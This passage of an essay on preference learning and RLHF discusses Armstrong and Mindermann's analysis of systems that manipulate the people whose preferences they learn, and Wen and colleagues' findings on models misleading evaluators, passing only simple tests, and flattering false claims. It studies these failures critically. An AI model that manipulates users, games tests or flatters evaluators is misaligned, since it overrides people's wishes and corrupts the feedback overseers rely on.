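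*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) claims that labelers who work under the same conditions may share the same bias. Companies often check labels by measuring how well labelers agree, but high agreement is not evidence against a shared bias. If a guide service asked all its labelers to compare lunches just before noon, when they were hungry, they might all overrate doughnuts and agree almost perfectly.

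### Systems that can change the person

In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Armstrong and Mindermann considered a system that can alter the person whose preferences it is learning. Their examples range from manipulative advertising to drugs and forced brain surgery. The same formal tools apply, since a person's policy already includes what she would do after being manipulated.

Suppose a patient version of the walker always eats at the café. Her guide can either leave her alone or show her an advertisement so powerful that she pursues doughnuts with perfect efficiency from then on. Armstrong and Mindermann list three planner-reward pairs that fit this kind of behavior.

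| How she plans | What she wants | What the advertisement did |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally throughout | The café before the advertisement, doughnuts after it | Changed her tastes |
| Rationally before it; afterwards she obeys it | The café before, doughnuts after | Took control of her, but happened to make her do what she now wants |
| Rationally before it; afterwards she obeys it | The café throughout | Made her act against her own wishes |

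They proposed using regret to tell manipulation from legitimate help. Under this test, a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behavior leads to high regret by that function. If she wants the café throughout, each doughnut costs her 9 − 1 = 8, so the advertisement overrode her preferences. If she now wants doughnuts, the regret is zero and the guide has done nothing wrong. The test gives opposite results for the same events, and choosing between them requires the correct reward function, which is what the observer was trying to find.

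The test also has no neutral starting point. If a guide could make the original, impatient walker rational but leaves her to buy her daily doughnut, he also puts her in a situation with high regret. By this definition, he overrides her preferences by doing nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledged that their formal setup did not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.

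They then argued that a system that tries to maximize a person's reward will often want to override her. Suppose the guide is 99 percent sure that the patient walker wants the café throughout, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that after the advertisement she would value doughnuts at 1,000. Leaving her alone is worth 9, while showing the advertisement is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11. With the impatient walker, the guide has a reason to override her even without that small chance, since forcing her into the café every day raises her reward from 1 to 9.

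A system trained on human feedback can influence the people who label its outputs. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved a model's wrong answers more often after RLHF, even though they earned more for judging correctly. A reward model trained on those approvals has no data on how the evaluators would have judged without that influence.

### Defenses of feedback

Supporters of feedback can accept all this and still reply that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues, whose program rests on this assumption, recognized an exception: if a question has only two possible answers, a person who can judge the answer could also have given it. They expected the assumption to hold again once the user asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one. Wen and colleagues' question task had this form, and the explanations misled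 people. The reply depends on labelers catching bad explanations more reliably than training makes them convincing. Labelers in that task had three minutes with a long passage, which was not enough, though more time might be.

Labelers can also have help. Wen and colleagues mention having other models break a task into parts, write tests, criticize an answer or debate it, but they noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgments with a few expensive ones by labelers who see everything, or letting labelers question the system about what it did. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that its answers are truthful. When a machine helps, the assumption has to be made about the helper instead, and the helper's own training may have depended on the same labelers.

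Better conditions can improve judgments without a helper. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task, so people with enough time can answer such questions well. It is less clear which conditions are good for questions about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values vary with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choices are rational after hearing an argument. More time would help the walker notice that a film leaves out her afternoon, but a company still would not know whether her judgment at home deserves more weight than her judgment at the shop door, or whether the argument that changed someone's mind improved their judgment.

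A computer can check some outcomes without a human labeler by running a program's tests or comparing an answer with a key. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness in this way, the models improved. This method assumes that the check covers what people care about. The programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, and models trained on only the two simplest learned to pass simple tests. Similarly, a guide's employer can check that the walker arrived at the café, but this doesn't show whether it was the right place to take her.

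The most modest reply is that nobody needs a perfect reward function. Leike and colleagues wanted a reward model accurate enough to work in practice, and systems more aligned than current ones. They pointed out that engineers can send people to the moon even though physicists have not unified gravity with the other forces. They also limited their plan to one agent serving one user and left aside the question of whose preferences it should follow. A company that trains a single chatbot for millions of people can't avoid that question, because its reward model will weigh their preferences against each other whether or not anyone has chosen the weights.

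Aiming for a modest target also works only if small errors stay small. In the flattery example, with the same labels and learned reward, the model's agreement with a false claim ranged from 60 to 98 percent depending on how strongly the model was trained to maximize that reward. A company can train less strongly and accept a less capable model, but how much less depends on the size of the error in the reward. Measuring that error requires some evidence of what people want besides their labels.
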